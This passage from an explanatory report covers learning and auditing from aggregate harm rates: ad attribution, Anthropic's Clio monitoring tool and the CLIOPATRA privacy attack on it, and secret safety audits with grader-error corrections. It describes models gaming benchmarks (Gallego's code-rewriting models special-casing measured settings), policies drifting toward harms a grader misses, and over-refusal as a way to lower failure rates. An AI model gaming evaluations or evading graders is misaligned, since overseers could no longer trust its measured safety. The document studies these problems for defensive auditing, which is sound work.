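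Apple uses a different method for apps. Its *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app ad performance* describes reports that arrive after a delay and contain less detail when there are fewer conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted). Apple assigns each conversion a data tier, which limits the detail in its report. The advertiser can count the reports but can't easily match one to a person, much like the learner of Pike-Burke and colleagues, who sees rewards without knowing which action produced them. If a harm-reporting system followed Apple's rule, reports on the rarest harms would be the least informative. Adjust, a company that sells advertising measurement, says in *WWDC26* (2026) that Apple announced no notable changes to measurement at its June 2026 developer conference.

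### Why Google withdrew its system

Google's version, Attribution Reporting, ran in Chrome. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chrome matched advertisements with later purchases on the user's own device, then sent out either limited, noisy reports on single events or noisy totals. Google had intended this and related tools to replace third-party cookies, but in mid-2024 it decided to leave the cookies on by default.

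That removed most of the reason to use the replacement. On 17 October 2025, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire Attribution Reporting and nine other technologies, citing low adoption. Lin (2025) set out the Chrome team's plan in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. The servers that computed the summary reports, which were the part most like a batch rate, would stop by late December 2025, and the rest would be removed from Chrome in mid-2026. In June 2026, Lin proposed disabling Attribution Reporting through a staged trial from Chrome version 150 and deleting its code in version 152.

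The system was still used on 19.7% of page loads that June, which makes "low adoption" an odd description. Lin attributes this figure to a small number of advertising companies with scripts on a very large number of sites. Grib and colleagues, whose measurements fit this explanation, visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. In the last week, about 21% of the sites where their crawler accepted cookies used Attribution Reporting, while Private Aggregation, a related tool for computing totals, was practically absent. Of 265 organisations approved to use the restricted tools, the crawler detected only 50 calling any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 in the last, though it could not always identify who had called Attribution Reporting.

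A possible successor is W3C's *Attribution Level 1*, a working draft from the body that sets web standards. W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* took up the proposal in June 2026. By then, the Chrome, Firefox and Safari teams had all worked on early code for private attribution, but nobody was yet tracking a finished implementation.

This evidence doesn't show how well models learn from the totals. A website that calls a measurement tool may use the results only to count sales. Applebaum and colleagues present LLP as a way to train purchase-prediction models on such reports, but their own advertising test, described earlier, used an ordinary click log with the labels hidden. Google's experience does suggest that companies won't switch to totals while individual records remain available. An AI developer that can read its own logs can also choose individual records over totals.

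### How Clio turns conversations into categories

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, releases descriptions of groups of conversations along with their sizes. Tamkin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations. A small language model answers a set question about each one, such as what the user wanted done, and has instructions to leave out private details.
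2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into groups, or *clusters*, sometimes thousands of them.
3. Clio discards every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a selection of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
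5. A final model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. Staff then browse what is left, arranged from broad categories down to narrow ones.

The process costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, and 84% of a similar set about harmful topics. They also had a model look for private information in 5,000 real conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw text, in 1.5% of the answers from the first step, and in none of the cluster summaries.

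### What Anthropic's safety staff do with it

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off two of these protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A few authorised employees can also trace a cluster back to the accounts in it. Besides the spam network, Anthropic found a set of accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. It also ran Clio after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

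In the cases of account abuse, staff used a cluster to decide where to look, then examined the accounts. To identify particular offenders, they therefore needed the individual records that an aggregate-only system withholds. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on a cluster, because it can include innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case of misuse, because it only detects patterns that many conversations share.

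One of their studies comes closer to learning from harm rates. They took 500,000 random conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had Claude score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For every cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements showed where the classifiers erred. The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with CVs, programming questions that touched on security, and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play.

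So rates for groups of similar conversations revealed which kinds of content a harm classifier handled badly. But Anthropic could calculate those rates only because it had a score and a flag for each conversation. It also treated Claude's concern scores as the truth. In a check on 200 conversations, their rank correlation with human scores was 0.84, which is good but doesn't rule out shared blind spots. And a flag applies to a whole conversation, in which Claude may have refused a forbidden request, so the 31% is not the share of Claude's answers that were harmful.

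### Why a cluster size is not a harm rate

In spring 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers use the tool. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude traffic, and Anthropic notes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Batch harm rates have the same weakness, because a biased judge and an unsafe policy can produce the same rate.

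Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. If a researcher asks Claude what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will find something, however small. The summaries can then exaggerate it, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

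Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The tool supports these by tallying answers to a multiple-choice question. For example, the yes-or-no question "Were any of Claude's answers harmful?" would give the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer, as judged by Claude.

Simple tallies can also reveal what the minimum cluster size was meant to hide. In one of Anthropic's examples, a report on 100 conversations shows that 70% of users had low frustration and 29% medium. The tool suppresses the third category because it is too small, but the reader can work out that one user's frustration was high. Anthropic does not count this as a breach of privacy unless it also reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

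### Recovering a diagnosis from the summaries

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outside attacker could learn something private about a particular user from Clio's published summaries. The attacker knows a few facts about the user and can add their own conversations to the data. The test ran on a local copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's system. In the main experiment, the copy processed 1,000 real chats from WildChat and one of 100 artificial medical chats at a time. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease from a list of 47.

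A language model that saw only those three facts named the right disease 22% of the time. With the summaries, a simple text search did better, by an amount that depended on which company's models ran the copy:

| Models running the copy | Disease named correctly | Attacker confident | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 20% | 100% |
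| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The first column includes lucky guesses made when the summaries revealed nothing. With Claude models, half of the 34% came from such guesses. The other half is more worrying, because the attacker could tell that those answers were right. Replacing the text search with a language model that read the summaries raised the 34% to 39%. The study's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions.

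Larger samples gave much better protection. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of diseases recovered with confidence fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% (two of the 100 target chats) among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain disclosures are a serious failure, and for those two patients they would be. Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them its top score. A rival system with formal privacy guarantees resisted the attack much better, but its summaries were less useful.

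Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it and commented on whether such an attack was feasible. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access. In an August 2026 appendix, it said that planting conversations was possible but would take effort far out of proportion to the reward. The attacker would not know when the sample would be drawn or what the researchers would ask, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000 and required at least 50 conversations per cluster, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000, and the target's own conversation would still have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being in the sample.

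Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design and timing beforehand. They also cite reports of misuse on a scale that makes planting many conversations more plausible.

Anthropic had also asked a privacy group at Imperial College London to attack the summaries from the three outside studies. In two weeks the group identified no users, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make the summaries less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. The Imperial result is consistent with CLIOPATRA, because the group worked from finished summaries and could not plant anything.

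Reporting only a harm rate would have stopped this attack, because a percentage cannot contain a diagnosis, but it would not stop every attack by someone who can add conversations. Annamalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's tool for studying ChatGPT use sorts conversations under fixed labels and publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. They did not test that tool, but they argue that an attacker could fill a group with their own accounts. An attacker who controlled 99 of the 100 accounts in a group would know 99 of the labels and could get the last one by subtraction. A minimum batch size therefore protects people only if whoever reads the report does not already know the labels of the other members of the batch.

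### Monitoring, not training

Anthropic describes using Clio for monitoring, research and finding faults in safety classifiers. In the 2026 pilot, for example, Anthropic passed categories that showed violations of its rules to its Safeguards team. Neither the original paper nor the reports on the pilot describe training Claude on the rates. The published figures lack several things needed to train a model on them.

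The first thing these reports leave out is the text of the conversations. An outside reader learns that classifiers flagged 31% of a role-play cluster, but not which conversations were in it or what they contained. Without the text, the reader can't train a harm classifier or calculate the gradient that would make those outputs less likely.

Tamkin and colleagues also give that figure without the number of conversations behind it. The 31% would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points if the cluster had 50 conversations, and about 0.65 if it had 5,000. The corrected label can't be calculated without the batch size, because k appears in the formula.

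The label's meaning would also have to stay the same, because old harm rates become misleading once the judge's standard changes. The problem is worse with Clio's open-ended clusters, since the categories change from one run to the next.

Finally, the developer has to know which version of the policy wrote the outputs. For METR's study, Anthropic chose a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare usage before and after. Separate harm rates before and after the release would show whether the new model was safer. A single rate for the whole period would mix outputs from two policies, but a training step needs outputs from the current one.

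Anthropic has all of this information internally, but it has little reason to train on averages because it also has the conversations and can score them one at a time. The outside researchers have only the averages. Advertising companies were in between, with a full record of each click but only a count of the purchases. An AI developer would be in the same position if, for example, a hospital reviewed the model's answers under its own confidentiality rules and sent back a harm rate for each numbered set of answers, which the developer already had on file.

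## Audits that return only a failure rate

An outside auditor can write test prompts, keep them secret, run each new version of a model on them and tell the developer only what share of the answers was harmful. The secrecy keeps the developer from training on the prompts, and withholding the individual verdicts keeps the developer from patching only the answers that failed. Training on test questions appears to have inflated scores on some public tests. According to *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, researchers who built a private version of a public arithmetic test found that several model families scored up to 13% lower on it.

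AILuminate, the safety benchmark that supplied the prompts for the sealed audit of Gemini, works this way. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of language models judges every answer, and the developer gets a grade from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. Excellent requires a harm rate of at most 0.1%. The other grades compare the model with a reference system based on the two safest small open models. The grader's details are also secret, because a developer could otherwise use the grader to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score without perfect safety.

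The reasoning test ARC-AGI also has hidden tasks. Under the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* testing policy, companies must agree not to keep the tasks sent to their models, and shouldn't expect repeated tests to help them improve a model. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate a computer through its screen, returns only aggregate metrics from its private set.

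### What one report contains

A failure rate over 1,000 answers can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits of information. It carries much less when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, the number of failures usually lies between 4 and 16, and the rate carries about 3.7 bits.

A system can pass an audit with no failures and still fail occasionally. No failures in 300 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

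Comparing versions takes more data. An auditor needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of telling a harm rate of 2% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts are more than enough, but with the 1,000 prompts for a single hazard, an auditor would detect that difference only about 45% of the time. Even if every answer were judged correctly, a model with a true harm rate of 0.2% on one hazard, twice the limit for an Excellent grade, would still get that grade about 41% of the time.

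The auditor can compare two versions more precisely than the developer can, because only the auditor sees which prompts each version failed. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that a paired test, which compares two entries item by item, has much more power when the entries tend to fail on the same items. If the safer version fails only on prompts that the other version also failed, about 800 prompts are enough, rather than 2,300. The auditor could then report only whether the new version is significantly safer.

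### How repeated testing wears out a secret test

A developer can fit a secret test using only its scores. Suppose a developer submits 100 variants of a policy to a test with 1,000 prompts. All the variants have a true harm rate of 2%, but they fail on different prompts. The lowest reported rate will typically be about 1%, so the best-scoring variant will seem to have halved the harm rate, though its true rate is still 2%. If the developer builds the next 100 variants from that one, they will inherit its chance advantage on these prompts, and selecting the best of them will add to it.

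This can happen to an honest developer. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst used the test set to check which features seemed to predict the label, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the same test set.

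Automated development can have the same effect. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading language models rewrite programs for graphics chips, keeping each rewrite that scored better on a fixed group of settings. Nobody told the models to game the score, but 16 of the 53 improvements (30%) failed on a setting that the search had never measured. In nine of those, the model had tuned the program to the measured settings, for example by adding a fast route for the exact value used in the benchmark. The models got much more detailed feedback than a single failure rate, so a harm audit that returns only that rate would probably become unreliable more slowly.

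Very precise scores can expose the hidden labels. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) shows how a contestant on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, could infer the correct answers to a hidden test a few at a time from the scores of successive entries, usually while rising in the ranking. A developer who can't see the audit's prompts would find this harder, and a rounded failure rate reveals less than a score with many decimal places.

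Ordinary reuse is often less damaging than these cases suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. But some tests get very heavy use. By 2024, the organisers of ARC had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting (*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, 2026). The foundation behind ARC now releases a new version of the test about once a year.

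### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the best earlier one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the earlier score, so the developer can't tell whether the latest version was slightly better or much worse.

For example, if the first reported harm rate is 2% and the margin is half a percentage point, the reported rate can fall at most four times. Over 1,000 submissions, the developer learns only when the rate fell and by how much, which is at most about 35 bits. A thousand ordinary reports on 1,000 prompts could contain about 4,000 bits.

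The Ladder sets no limit on the number of submissions. With n prompts and m submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score is at most of order (log(mn)/n)^(1/3), while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow like √(m/n). When they simulated an attack on a test with 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became misleading, but the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. When they used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest, the top ten barely changed.

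A developer can get around the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound in which the size of the test grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A more serious problem for safety is that the Ladder guarantees only the score of the best version so far. If a new version is more harmful than the last, the developer gets the old rate again and no warning. An auditor would have to report such setbacks separately, which would reveal more about the test.

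Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout algorithm, needs a practice set that the developer can see and a hidden set from the same source. The auditor measures each version's failure rate on both sets. If the two rates differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the developer gets only the practice rate. If they differ by more, the developer gets the hidden rate with noise added. The auditor stops answering after giving a fixed number of these noisy rates.

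The noise makes the answers differentially private. Dwork and colleagues use this to prove that, with high probability, every answer stays close to the true rate until the budget runs out. The number of submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the two rates disagree grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. AILuminate already has suitable prompts, because MLCommons, the industry association that runs it, drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool.

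Neither method is ready for rare harm. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four percentage points in their simulation, so a practice harm rate of 0.3% and a hidden rate of 3% would count as agreeing. Their proof would require more than a billion prompts to keep 1,000 answers within one percentage point with a budget of ten, though they say its settings aren't meant for direct use. The Ladder's general formula, which allows for any score between 0 and 1, requires more than 50 million prompts for 1,000 submissions, a half-point margin and a further half-point error. For a policy that starts at 2% and can improve only four times, a rough calculation gives about 60,000.

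### When the grader is wrong

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With a true harm rate of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the reported rate is about 1.4%. Harmful answers contribute 0.45 percentage points and harmless ones almost 1 point, so about two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless.

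Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (1.445% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled sample and adds a confidence interval for the corrected rate.

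The sample used to estimate the grader's false-alarm rate has to be large when harm is rare. If the grader flags 1.2% of harmless answers but the auditor assumes 1%, the corrected harm rate will be 0.72% instead of the true 0.5%. Estimating the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 answers that people have confirmed to be harmless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, so its true false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to about 9%. That estimate was good enough for the study but would be far too imprecise for measuring a harm rate of 0.5%.

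Ghosh and colleagues say grader error is AILuminate's largest source of error. They designed the grader to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. They argue that grading against a reference system substantially reduces the effect, since the reference's rate is inflated too. Some bias remains, though. Suppose the grader catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If the reference has a true rate of 1% and a new model 0.3%, their reported rates will be about 3% and 2.3%. The new model's true rate qualifies it for Very Good, which requires at most half the reference's rate, but it will get only Good. A perfectly safe model would have a reported rate of 2%, which is too high for Excellent.

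The effect of false alarms on training depends on where they fall. If the grader flags every kind of harmless answer 1% of the time, the reported rate is 0.89 times the true rate plus 1%. A training step based on it still points in the right direction on average, but is slightly shorter and noisier. Real graders tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of answer, as Anthropic's classifiers did with CVs and statistics for game monsters. Suppose all the false alarms in the example are harmless answers about computer security. If the policy stopped giving these, the reported rate would fall from 1.4% to 0.45%, whereas if it stopped giving harmful answers, the rate would fall only to 1%. Training on this rate would therefore also train the policy against harmless security answers.

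### Lowering the rate without becoming safer

Refusing more requests is the easiest way to lower a failure rate. AILuminate's rules forbid developers from analysing its hazard topics and tuning a model to refuse questions about them selectively. Even accidental violations can lead to a permanent ban. But a failure rate alone can't show whether a developer has tuned a model this way. The auditor also needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and how useful its answers are on ordinary tasks.

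A model can also have a low failure rate because it is incompetent. In a pilot test that paired images with questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models appeared safe only because they had misunderstood the requests. A more capable successor could be more dangerous even with the same safety training. Testing whether a model understood the requests would help distinguish safety from incompetence.

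Policies can also shift towards harms that the grader misses, as in the earlier example of dose answers in verse. Correcting for the grader's known error rates doesn't help. Suppose a policy's true harm rate stays at 2% and the grader's specificity stays at 99%, but training changes the style of the harmful answers so that the grader catches only 45% of them instead of 90%. The reported rate falls from 2.8% to 1.9%. The standard correction makes the apparent improvement larger, with a fall from 2% to 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of accuracy estimates for several models relies on the grader being equally accurate on all of them. Training against the grader undermines that assumption.

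To detect this shift, people have to read some of the answers that the grader passed. In a random sample of 300, they would expect about three missed harms after the change in style, compared with less than one before it. A sample of a thousand or more would give a clearer comparison. A second grader, built differently and never used in training, could check many more answers. A growing gap between its rate and the first grader's would be a warning sign.

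Auditors should also test with prompts from more determined attackers. AILuminate's main test covers people who ask directly or use simple pretexts, but not experts who adapt their attack to the model. MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark that measures how much a model's safety falls under deliberate attack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), every model tested became less safe under such attacks, including several leading models rated Good or Very Good in ordinary use. The report also cites studies in which training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

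### Choosing what to report

An auditor can give more detail than a single rate, at some cost to the secrecy of the test:

| Report | What the developer can learn | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rate | Which version is safer overall | A few bits per report |
| Rates by category | Which kinds of request cause harm | Several rates per report, which makes the test easier to overfit |
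| Rates for random subsets | How much the rate varies by chance | Little if membership is secret, but possibly every label if it is known and the subsets overlap |
| A few disclosed examples | What harmful answers look like | The disclosed prompts, and hints about similar ones |

When an audit returns only an overall rate, it is hard to tell why the score changed, a problem *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes for closed benchmarks. Keeping a test secret also doesn't ensure that it measures what users need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies choose what to improve in response to benchmark scores. Keeping the benchmarks private brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most of them but widened the gap on a few. The simulation is highly simplified, and the paper presents it as a source of hypotheses.

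Category rates are probably the most useful addition for learning. An overall rate of 1% across AILuminate's 12 equal categories could mean 1% in each, or 12% in one and none in the rest, and category rates would show which. The developer could then write new prompts for the worst category, label the answers individually and train on them, without seeing any of the auditor's prompts.

But category rates also make it easier to fit a system to the test, by accident or on purpose. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting many systems that sent each prompt to one of two models at random, then combining the choices that had scored well. They compared feedback that revealed only new overall records with feedback that revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The final system came first on the reused test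 but not on fresh questions in 49% of trials with overall records and 95% with task scores. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, far more than a safety auditor would need to allow, so an auditor could keep the number of submissions low and release category rates occasionally.

Testing on random subsets of the prompts does more to keep the test valid than to help the developer learn which outputs are unsafe. An auditor with 12,000 prompts could divide them into 12 sets of 1,000, use each set for one report and then retire it. No earlier report could have helped the developer fit the new set, so the ordinary error margins would apply, but the standard error would be about 3.5 times as large as with all 12,000 prompts. AILuminate and *NitiBench+* both keep some questions in reserve to replace those that have leaked or that developers have overfitted.

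Disclosed examples give the developer the most information per item, but the developer may repair only those items. If 120 of 12,000 answers fail and the auditor discloses ten, fixing only those ten lowers the rate from 1% to 0.92%. The auditor should remove disclosed examples from the hidden set, so that the next report shows whether the repair also worked on other prompts. Descriptions of the hidden test can reveal as much as examples. In Gallego's experiment, three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, and some models wrote code specifically for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and ran the search again, all four cases of such code disappeared.

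A practice set avoids using up hidden prompts, and it can also help detect overfitting if its questions are as difficult as the hidden ones. On *NitiBench+*, models' scores on the released and hidden questions differ by 0.05 points on average, so a model that does much better on the released questions has probably trained on them. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical rules, publishes 30 questions and hides 112. Models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions on average, so a model that had memorised some of them might still not score higher on them. Where the two sets differ in difficulty, the auditor can track how the gap changes over time, as the ARC Prize Foundation does. If scores on the hidden tasks start to catch up with those on the public tasks, the hidden tasks may have leaked or developers may have overfitted to them.
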